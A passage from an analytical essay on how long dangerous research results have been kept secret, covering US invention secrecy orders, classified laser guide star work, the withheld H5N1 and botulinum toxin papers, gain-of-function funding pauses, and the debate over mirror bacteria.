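A secrecy order also cannot undo what an inventor has already published. American law lets inventors disclose an invention up to a year before they apply for a patent, and Nestor argues that a 2013 reform worsened the problem by widening the exceptions.

### Eleven thousand wartime secrets

Congress revived a secrecy programme from the First World War on 1 July 1940. Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed related to defence, and staff from four agencies reviewed it. A single agency could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one. At the height of the war, more than half the applications became secret in the most affected fields, which included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

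The government's records of this programme are unusually useful for measuring the effects of secrecy because they list thousands of ordinary secrets. Historians usually learn of secrets one at a time, and mostly of the ones that became famous. Officials lifted some of the secrecy orders early, mostly during 1945, but the majority ended together on 30 November 1945, whether or not anyone had leaked or rediscovered the inventions. Fewer than 800 orders, most of them on nuclear energy, remained in force after the end of that year. Two of the wartime applications, both on cryptography, stayed secret until 2000. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications, as well as about 13,000 patents on inventions that officials had reviewed and decided not to make secret.

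Gross measured follow-on invention mainly by patent citations. Examiners cite earlier patents that resemble an application, so a citation shows that somebody later invented something similar. Officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would make secrecy look good for research. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

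Gross therefore compared inventions that were kept secret for longer and shorter periods. Most of the orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from the summer of 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured how secret patents did relative to ordinary patents in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap changed as secrecy got shorter.

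Among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940, after adjustment. Inventions that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern, so the review itself was probably not the cause. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years without suppressing the ideas permanently.

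### Lost sales and abandoned fields

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 word stems that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the stems from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

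This is weaker evidence than the citations. It concerns one company, Du Pont, and an earlier version of the study, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), reported that the result came from words in other companies' patents. Only 12 of the word stems came from Du Pont's own secret patents, too few to show whether the company had held back its own inventions. Du Pont may also have sold some products under less revealing names.

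Firms with a large share of their wartime patent applications made secret were also more likely to stop patenting in those fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks they more likely cut back or redirected their research, because he would expect a switch to trade secrets to be more common among large firms.

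The citation result has weaknesses too. Gross found no effect when he looked at all inventors together; the effect appeared only when he separated out the government's research contractors. His reason is plausible, since contractors could get permission to share secret inventions. But the length of secrecy depended entirely on filing date, so any change during the war in how officials chose inventions could distort the comparison, though Gross found little sign of one. The citation record begins only in February 1947, so it misses any earlier follow-on patents. He got similar results by tracking new words in patent titles, which avoids that gap, but fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

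Even if the estimate is right, how much the country lost remains unclear. About 85 per cent of patents from the period eventually received a citation, and the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

### Did the secrets hold?

Gross tested this by counting words in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, authors used new words from secret patents no more often than new words from other patents. In 1945, use of the words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. He concludes that the orders, together with the government's other wartime security measures, kept sensitive technology out of public view.

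That is a reasonable conclusion about the public, but it reveals little about what Germany or Japan knew. One of the words was "fission", which was rare in books until 1945, although physicists everywhere had known about it since January 1939. Another was "radar", which Germany had developed independently. Books can show when a subject became widely discussed, and the end of the war would have made radar and fission famous even without secrecy orders. Gross's count also cannot separate the effect of the orders from that of military classification, which covered much of the same research.

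### The orders in force today

Congress made the system permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The latest official figure, from Patent Office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, is 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. A video about the orders, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 for the following year.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
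|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The government lifted only 81 orders in these five years, or about one in 375 each year. Most of the orders are therefore still in force, and nobody outside the government can say how long they will last or whether a rival already has the inventions.

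Most secrecy orders cover work that the government did or paid for. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and most affected inventions appear to have military uses. The government does not publish its current criteria. The last readable list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971 and includes chemical weapons, solar cells, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. When the Federation asked for newer lists, the pages it received were almost entirely blacked out.

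### Making a star with a laser

Classification, like secrecy orders, can keep defence research from civilian scientists. The US military classified its work on laser guide stars from the beginning, and astronomers who later did the same work have described what they missed.

Stars twinkle because patches of air at different temperatures bend their light by different amounts. The same effect blurs the images in large telescopes. In theory, a ten-metre telescope can show detail about fifty times finer than the best night air allows. In 1953 the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed a remedy now called adaptive optics. The telescope measures how the air has distorted the light of a bright "guide star", and small pistons bend a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion. They must do this within a few thousandths of a second, before the air changes.

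The guide star must be bright and close enough to the target that its light passes through the same air. For visible light, less than one per cent of the sky has a suitable natural star. A laser can make an artificial one anywhere. Physics Today's *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992) describes two methods. In the first, the operators focus a laser a few kilometres up, where air molecules scatter some of its light back to the telescope. But light from such a nearby point spreads out in a cone, while light from a distant star arrives in parallel rays, so the two pass through partly different air. The resulting error grows with the telescope's diameter to the power 5/3, so doubling the diameter roughly triples the error.

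The second method reduces this error by placing the artificial star much higher. A laser tuned to 589 nanometres makes sodium atoms glow in a natural layer about 90 kilometres up. At that height, sodium can produce a spot more than 10,000 times brighter than ordinary scattering from a laser of the same power. Both methods still need a natural star to correct for movement of the whole image. The air deflects the laser beam equally on the way up and down, so the artificial star seems to stay still when the image moves. The natural star can be much fainter than an ordinary guide star.

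### Ten years of classified astronomy

Julius Feinleib, who worked for a Massachusetts optics company, suggested the first method in 1981 in a classified proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The physicist Will Happer proposed the sodium method the following year in a classified report by Jason, a group of scientists who advise the government. The military wanted clear pictures of satellites and a way to keep laser weapons focused through the air. The methods were also obviously useful to astronomers, and some people at the 1982 Jason meeting regretted that they could not tell them.

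In 1983 Robert Fugate's team at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico aimed a laser almost exactly at Polaris, the North Star. The distortions in the laser light closely matched those in the starlight. In August 1988 a group from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used a laser guide star to correct a telescope's image, and in February 1989 Fugate's team made such corrections continuously.

Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, two astronomers in France, had published the idea in 1985 without knowing about the classified work. The American military therefore had the idea to itself for about four years. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois began testing the French proposal, unaware that Fugate had run similar experiments four years earlier. Thompson's group then completed a detailed design for a laser-guided telescope. Thompson later recalled in *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*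 that the Air Force had already built one nearly identical to the designs astronomers were publishing.

The astronomers' open research helped persuade the military to disclose its own work. Military scientists followed the astronomers' papers and also heard about their plans from Wayne Van Citters, who ran the National Science Foundation's programme for astronomical instruments. Fugate said they did not want astronomers to reinvent the technique or taxpayers to pay for it twice. He doubted this would have been enough without the end of the Cold War. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, had also helped by cancelling its ground-based laser, which had depended heavily on adaptive optics. Declassification still took about a year.

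On 27 May 1991 Fugate told nearly 400 people at an astronomy meeting in Seattle that "laser guide star adaptive optics works!" He showed them a double star before and after correction. The Air Force historian Duffner writes in *Revolutionary Imaging* that the audience was briefly silent and that many were stunned by how much the military had already done.

Thompson estimated that the 1991 disclosure let astronomers expect laser-guided telescopes five to ten years sooner than they had planned. Earlier disclosure would not necessarily have brought the telescopes forward by another ten years. In the early 1980s many astronomers thought adaptive optics impractical at any price, and a national observatory project that began in 1984 ended unfinished because other work took priority. The equipment also took time to build. By December 1994, more than three years after the announcement, the only laser-guided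 telescope producing scientific results was still the Air Force's. Secrecy probably delayed astronomers by a few years and led them to spend effort repeating the experiments.

### When a delay is worth its cost

The case for secrecy orders is strongest in a war, when an enemy could copy a device much faster than invent it. The order has to last only as long as the device gives an advantage. Wartime officials asked whether an invention was directly relevant to the war and whether the enemy could use the information, and they could lift an order if the enemy already had something comparable. A gap in a chemical catalogue until 1949 matters little compared with the lives that a new radar could save. Companies sometimes choose secrecy for similar reasons. Gross mentions that SpaceX has avoided patents because it expected Chinese competitors to use them as a "recipe book".

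This argument gets weaker once capable outsiders are close to the same finding. Classification may have kept the idea of laser guide stars from the Soviet Union until 1985, when Foy and Labeyrie published it in the open literature. But the Soviet physicist Vladimir Linnik had suggested a beacon eight to ten kilometres up in 1957, probably imagining one on an aircraft. After 1985, the Americans could still hide how well laser guide stars worked and how to build them. Those details might have saved a rival years of experiments, but secrecy also kept them from American astronomers.

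Secrecy can also leave the military with worse equipment. When officials met in August 1945 to discuss ending the wartime orders, some warned that continuing them in peacetime would prevent civilian users from finding and fixing faults in new inventions before the armed forces needed them. They gave radio and radar as examples.

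## How long were dangerous pathogen results held back?

The best-known attempts to keep dangerous biology results out of print lasted four to fourteen months. In December 2011 US government advisers asked two teams to remove details of how they had made bird flu more contagious, and both papers appeared in full by the following June. In 2013 the discoverers of a new toxin left its gene sequence out of their papers, and the sequence became public late the next year. The US government has since done more to stop such experiments than to hide their results.

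Dual-use research has a peaceful purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, could help both vaccine makers and someone trying to start an epidemic. Most of this work happens in universities, where scientists build their careers on publishing. Since 1985, American policy has been to either classify government-funded basic research or leave it unrestricted, so officials have few ways to keep an unclassified paper from the public. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, reviews difficult cases but can only make recommendations. In 2005 it reviewed a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and supported publishing it in full.

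### Two teams and a bird flu virus

By the end of 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. Almost all had caught it from birds, and virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately studied the question in ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Both produced viruses that passed between ferrets through the air, and both had American government funding.

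Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as saying that a "stupid" experiment had worked and that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Any flu laboratory now knew that the experiment could succeed, whatever the journals later left out, much as Fior's boast had revealed that cubic equations could be solved.

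Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The editors asked the advisory board for its opinion. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* dates Kawaoka's submission to November, but this must be too late, because *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* dates the board's evaluation of both papers to October. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish only versions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed the request on.

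The board asked for the conclusions to be published and the methods to be shared only with approved scientists. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request unprecedented in the history of research. That is an overstatement, since American physicists had a committee deciding which fission papers to hold back in 1940. But those physicists were preparing for a war, and most of their papers were withheld in full.

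### The case for cutting the papers, and the case against

The board feared that someone could use the papers to make a flu virus deadlier than the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board accepted that the research might help with vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds, but thought these benefits too small to justify the risk. It also worried, though less strongly at first, that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and have an accident.

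Supporters of full publication answered that health officials in countries with infected poultry needed to know which changes in the virus to look for. They also argued that other scientists needed to check the work, especially because nobody knew how well results in ferrets would apply to people. Some doubted that the cuts would stop anyone capable of doing the experiment, since a skilled virologist could work out much of the method from earlier papers. They thought an amateur would be unable to follow even complete instructions.

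This last argument depends on who the likely attacker is. A government weapons laboratory would lose perhaps a few months working out the missing details. A group without training would lack the tacit knowledge to use them. Removing the details would make the most difference to people in between, such as a competent biologist working alone, and nobody knew how many of them might want to start a pandemic. The accident argument also applies to well-meaning laboratories. Removing the details could discourage some of them from repeating the work, but it could not make the existing viruses safer.

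The two teams had also reached similar results at about the same time, so neither could have kept the finding to itself by staying silent. The American government could influence both teams only because it had funded them.

### Why nobody could run a list of trusted readers

The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details. Officials planned to give approved researchers the complete papers but never found a workable way to do it.

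One difficulty was legal. The papers were not classified, so anyone could have used freedom-of-information law to request any copy the American government held. Export-control law generally does not cover published research, but sending unpublished details to a scientist abroad might require a licence. The Dutch government decided that Fouchier needed one to send his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April 2012.

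Someone would also have had to decide who counted as trustworthy. Health officials and veterinarians in Asia and the Middle East were among those with the best claim to the details, but they worked far from the agencies that would have vetted them. Flu monitoring depends on countries sending virus samples to foreign laboratories. Indonesia had stopped doing so a few years earlier because it feared that it could not afford the resulting vaccines, and governments had agreed on new sharing rules only in 2011. An American list that left out scientists in the countries supplying the samples could have revived that dispute, but a long list would have given hundreds of people the chance to leak the details.

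In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, the journals and officials from several countries in Geneva. They saw no quick way to set up a list of people allowed to see the withheld details, and concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing partial versions immediately.

### The board changes its mind

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its recommendation after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by twelve to six to publish the main content of Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, although many people had assumed it did after his remarks in Malta. The board also heard new evidence that the findings could help with monitoring, and it now thought the details would not immediately enable misuse. Michael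 Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get this outcome.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the request, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after it. The request delayed publication by less than that, since the journals had planned to print the shortened versions in March, and papers on this scale often spend months in review anyway. No outsider is known to have repeated either experiment in that time. The delay gave the authors time to correct a frightening misunderstanding about Fouchier's virus, but it is hard to see how it protected the public.

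### The flu researchers' moratorium

In January 2012, while the papers were on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this research. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they agreed not to create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already did. They defended their research as safe and important, but said governments and the public needed time to discuss it.

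The group extended the 60-day pause, and it lasted a year. In the autumn, three leading members argued that work should resume because some countries had met the conditions for it. In January 2013 all 39 signatories and one newcomer declared the moratorium over, except in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, which then included the United States, and for American-funded work abroad. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government released new policies on 21 February.

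Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement from a smaller group of physicists in 1939. The flu researchers had some advantages. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and Fouchier and Kawaoka had already established who had found what. They also knew that governments might impose stricter limits. The signatories gave up a year of new results, but the moratorium did not keep the existing results secret, because they were published halfway through it.

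### A toxin with a condition attached

In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism, in a strain of bacteria from a sick infant. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, antibodies that bind the poison before it reaches the nerves. The team reported that the antitoxins against the seven known types, A to G, did not neutralise the new one, which they called H.

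Scientists normally put a new gene's sequence in a public database when they publish. The Californian team asked the journal to let them leave it out, because the sequence might help someone obtain the toxin. After consulting several government agencies, they agreed to release it once an effective treatment was available. Other scientists could test in a laboratory whether that condition had been met. The board had set no such condition for printing the flu papers' missing details.

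Government scientists published the strain's genome in December 2014, about fourteen months after the original papers. By then they had probably learned that the condition was already met. In 2015 a team led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that the toxin was a hybrid of parts resembling types A and F, and that existing antitoxin against type A eliminated its effects. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which two of the original discoverers co-wrote, classed the toxin as immunologically equivalent to a hybrid type, HA.

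The discoverers had thus withheld the sequence to guard against a gap in treatment that did not exist. They could not have known this without further tests, and caution was reasonable if their first results were right. But *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that their decision may also have increased the risk. Other laboratories use sequences to design tests for a toxin and to develop treatments, so withholding a sequence can delay the discovery that would make it safe to publish. One way to avoid this delay is to give the sequence and the bacteria early to a few laboratories that can test treatments. Such a short list is much easier to manage than one covering the world's flu researchers.

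Outsiders had little chance of working out the toxin's sequence by reasoning. They needed the bacteria, which were in a freezer in California, or another patient with the same strain. The flu viruses, by contrast, had been produced by two teams from widely available starting material.

### Stopping the money

Ehrlich (2014) observed in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. That summer, a safety lapse at the CDC potentially exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. These incidents made it harder to argue that even the best laboratories were safe, although neither involved an enhanced virus.

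On 17 October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Such experiments are a kind of gain-of-function research, a broad term for altering an organism so that it gains new abilities. The government also asked researchers already doing this work to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let about half of the roughly twenty affected projects continue.

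The pause lasted three years and two months, until 19 December 2017. NIH then added an extra review for proposals to make viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Reviewers later approved new experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The government did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them from *Science* in February 2019.

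After the COVID-19 pandemic, the White House published broader rules in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them partly to concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the rules within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed with no new policy.

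NIH had to decide which projects to stop. Its June 2025 definition, reproduced in University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), covered research that could cause disease by making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible. NIH halted 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

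### The rules in late 2026

The replacement policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, ends federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and has any of seven outcomes. These include making a disease-causing agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. If a project only might have such an outcome, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who unexpectedly get a banned result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

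The policy gives officials no general power to suppress a paper. A project's safety plan may require its scientists to warn a journal before submitting, and journals "could consider" stricter review. Universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, though the policy does not explain how to recognise it. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the government does not intend to impede publication of basic or applied research. However, officials may count dangerous information among a project's possible harms, so they can refuse to pay for an experiment because of what its paper would reveal.

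Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

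NIH has been slow to issue the guidance on which the flagged projects depend. Its notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept them on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. In one place the policy gives agencies 120 days to do this, until 17 November, and in another 180 days, until January 2027. In mid-November *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the NIH requirements as pending.

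| What people held back | Did the result already exist? | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of Kawaoka's flu paper | Yes | December 2011 to May 2012 | 4½ months |
| Details of Fouchier's flu paper | Yes | December 2011 to June 2012 | 6 months |
| Botulinum toxin sequence | Yes | October 2013 to December 2014 | 14 months |
| New H5N1 experiments, by agreement | No | January 2012 to January 2013 | 1 year |
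| American funding for flu, SARS and MERS experiments | No | October 2014 to December 2017 | 3 years 2 months |
| American funding for projects flagged in 2025 | No, or only partly | From May 2025, still on hold in November 2026 | At least 18 months |

Pauses in research lasted longer than most results were kept secret, partly because a government can refuse to fund work without having to persuade anyone to keep quiet. The two lengths are not strictly comparable, though, because paused research produces no results that could leak.

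### Did the work continue elsewhere?

The 2012 moratorium had signatories in Europe and Asia as well as America, so it covered most of the important laboratories. The 2014 funding pause covered only American money, and other governments did not adopt an equivalent, so scientists abroad could continue with their own countries' support. A team in Harbin, China, had already shown that it could do such work in May 2013, when it published experiments on hybrids of H5N1 and human flu that spread through the air between guinea pigs.

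Even American funding did not stop completely. During the pause, researchers in Wuhan used an NIH grant to make hybrids of bat coronaviruses related to SARS. NIH had decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover this work, because it did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. Critics have disputed that judgement ever since. What the pause covered depended heavily on its definition, which required officials to predict the result of an experiment before deciding whether to allow it.

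The 2026 policy closes part of this gap by ending American funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requiring checks on laboratories elsewhere. Foreign governments can still pay for the same experiments. The policy also does not ban privately funded work in the United States, which would require new legislation. Universities that take federal money must report such work each year, but the only risk for an institution without federal funding is that it may be refused that funding later.

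## Can research such as mirror life be stopped before there is a result to hide?

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to build mirror bacteria, which they feared could cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants. Before that, a small group had discussed the danger privately for almost three years. No laboratory is known to be trying to make such an organism, but nobody yet knows how to make one, so holding back has been easy.

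### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no amount of turning makes one match the other. Chemists call such molecules chiral. The difference matters when one molecule has to fit another. For example, one form of the chemical carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

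Living things mostly use only one of the two mirror-image forms of each chiral molecule. Their DNA contains right-handed sugars, and their proteins are chains of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all its chiral molecules reversed. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article that carried the warning, explains that such a bacterium could work as well as an ordinary one because its parts would still fit one another. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, since it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

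The danger of a mirror bacterium would come from its contact with other living things. Ordinary bacteria often get through damaged skin or the gut lining, and the immune system normally destroys them. It detects them with receptors that fit ordinary molecules and might miss mirror ones. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and amoebae might be unable to digest it.

Much of the food around a mirror bacterium would also be the wrong shape for it to use. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, are not chiral, and many common bacteria can live on them. Sebastian Oehm, one of the article's authors, said in an interview for Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* that mirror bacteria would multiply slowly but could still reach huge numbers, because so little would kill them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species,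 including humans.

### From an exciting project to a warning

Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, after chemists made a mirror-image protein. They wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Few biologists took the warning seriously, because a single protein was so far from a living cell.

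In February 2019 some thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute and attended the meeting, recalled in an interview that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, 2026). The foundation awarded nearly $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Chinese and European funders supported similar research.

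The same year, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror life. Ornes writes that someone at the foundation had suggested the subject, while Zimmer (2024) writes in *The New York Times* that Esvelt took his worries to the foundation. In February 2022 Esvelt explained his worries over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and a founding member of the board that had reviewed the bird flu papers. Esvelt hoped Relman would find a mistake, but neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

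By late 2023 these conversations had become an organised investigation. Its leaders asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The participants included people who wanted to build the cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 grants. She and her colleagues decided to abandon the work. In the second half of 2024 the group wrote up its findings and briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments. It published the *Science* article and a 299-page technical report on 12 December.

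The private period lasted two years and ten months from the dinner, or about five years from the start of Esvelt's funding. The dinner is the better starting point, because Esvelt had not checked his suspicion with a specialist before then. The group was withholding a detailed assessment, but the basic worry had been in print for 32 years, and anyone could have followed it up.

The group published mainly because silence would not have stopped well-meaning scientists. According to Zadeh, the technical report warned that ordinary research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Szilard had wanted to keep a dangerous fact from German physicists in 1939, whereas this group had to explain the danger to the scientists who might create mirror life.

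Its members also thought they had time. According to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, Relman told a Stanford audience in 2025 that nobody would read the warning and make a mirror organism "by next week". The technical report estimated that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. But the warning will still be in print if the work becomes cheap, and could then give an attacker the idea. The added risk is probably small, since the goal was already public from the grants.

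### How strong is the evidence?

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. He says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

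Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Both findings could be right, because the response may vary with the molecule and the animal. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh and a co-author of the warning, was also unworried at first, since mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the steps that precede antibody production. The cells that first detect and seize an invader use chiral receptors, so they might never signal the rest of the immune system to respond. However, some of the sugars that the immune system uses to recognise cells occur in both mirror forms, and it can detect both.

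Ireland describes computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which suggested that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Perrin's idea of mirror antibiotics is more promising, at least for patients. Adamala and colleagues accept that such drugs might give some local protection, but nobody could treat all the world's wild plants and animals.

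Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would lose to natural ones in the competition for food. Mirror bacteria could eat glycerol, but that only partly answers his objection, because natural bacteria eat it too.

The claim that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is the easiest to check, because scientists can expose immune cells to mirror molecules without making an organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such experiments. The evidence already seems good enough to justify not building mirror bacteria, which would do little that scientists can't do in other ways. Restricting research on useful mirror molecules would need stronger evidence, because it would sacrifice much greater benefits.

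### Many recommendations and one rule

In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. Two people who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health that year that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life. In July UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

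The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the warning's authors had helped found. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the workshop's proceedings, records a wide range of opinions without endorsing any. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argued for steps such as a global forum to agree on limits, according to United Nations University.

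None of these recommendations is binding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have refused to pay for work towards mirror organisms, but in February 2026 Ireland still saw no sign of a formal moratorium. The closest to a binding rule is the American policy of 20 July, which ended federal funding for making mirror organisms but did not restrict private or foreign funding.

Eleven days later RAND, an American research organisation, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which rejects secrecy as "infeasible and destabilizing". The paper argues that the materials and skills are already spread around the world. It recommends that the United States seek agreement with other scientific powers, especially China, and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying.

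A promise not to pursue the research would have made little sense in the race for the atomic bomb, because each side feared being left without the weapon. It makes more sense for mirror life, because a country that copied a rival's mirror bacterium would gain no protection by doing so. But Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before someone succeeds, so it would be hard to check that others were keeping their word.

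### The mirror ribosome

Nearly everyone in the debate wants research on single mirror molecules to continue. These molecules cannot reproduce, and drugs made from them could last longer because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Scientists disagree about research on the steps between a single molecule and a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues proposed preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

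Some scientists would stop the research earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins. Each contains more than fifty proteins as well as folded RNA, and nobody has made a mirror one. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards one for a decade, and in 2025 he wrote that his laboratory was still years away. He thinks a mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins for medicine more efficiently than existing chemistry, and that it would still be far from a living organism.

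Adamala thinks the rest of the path to mirror life would be fairly straightforward once someone had a mirror ribosome. Glass says a mirror ribosome would shorten the usual estimate of ten to thirty years. Ellington has doubts about the danger but told the National Academies workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. Another participant thought significant obstacles could remain after it.

Oehm favours a limit well before the creation of a mirror organism, because scientists may slightly exceed any limit, and slightly exceeding a late one could be disastrous. An early limit would also block more of the useful research. How much would be lost depends on how far a mirror ribosome would improve on existing chemistry, which nobody can measure without building one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody build one, but could accept it if scientists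 never put one into a cell. However, scientists who promised this could not bind others who learned their method.

### The recombinant DNA pause

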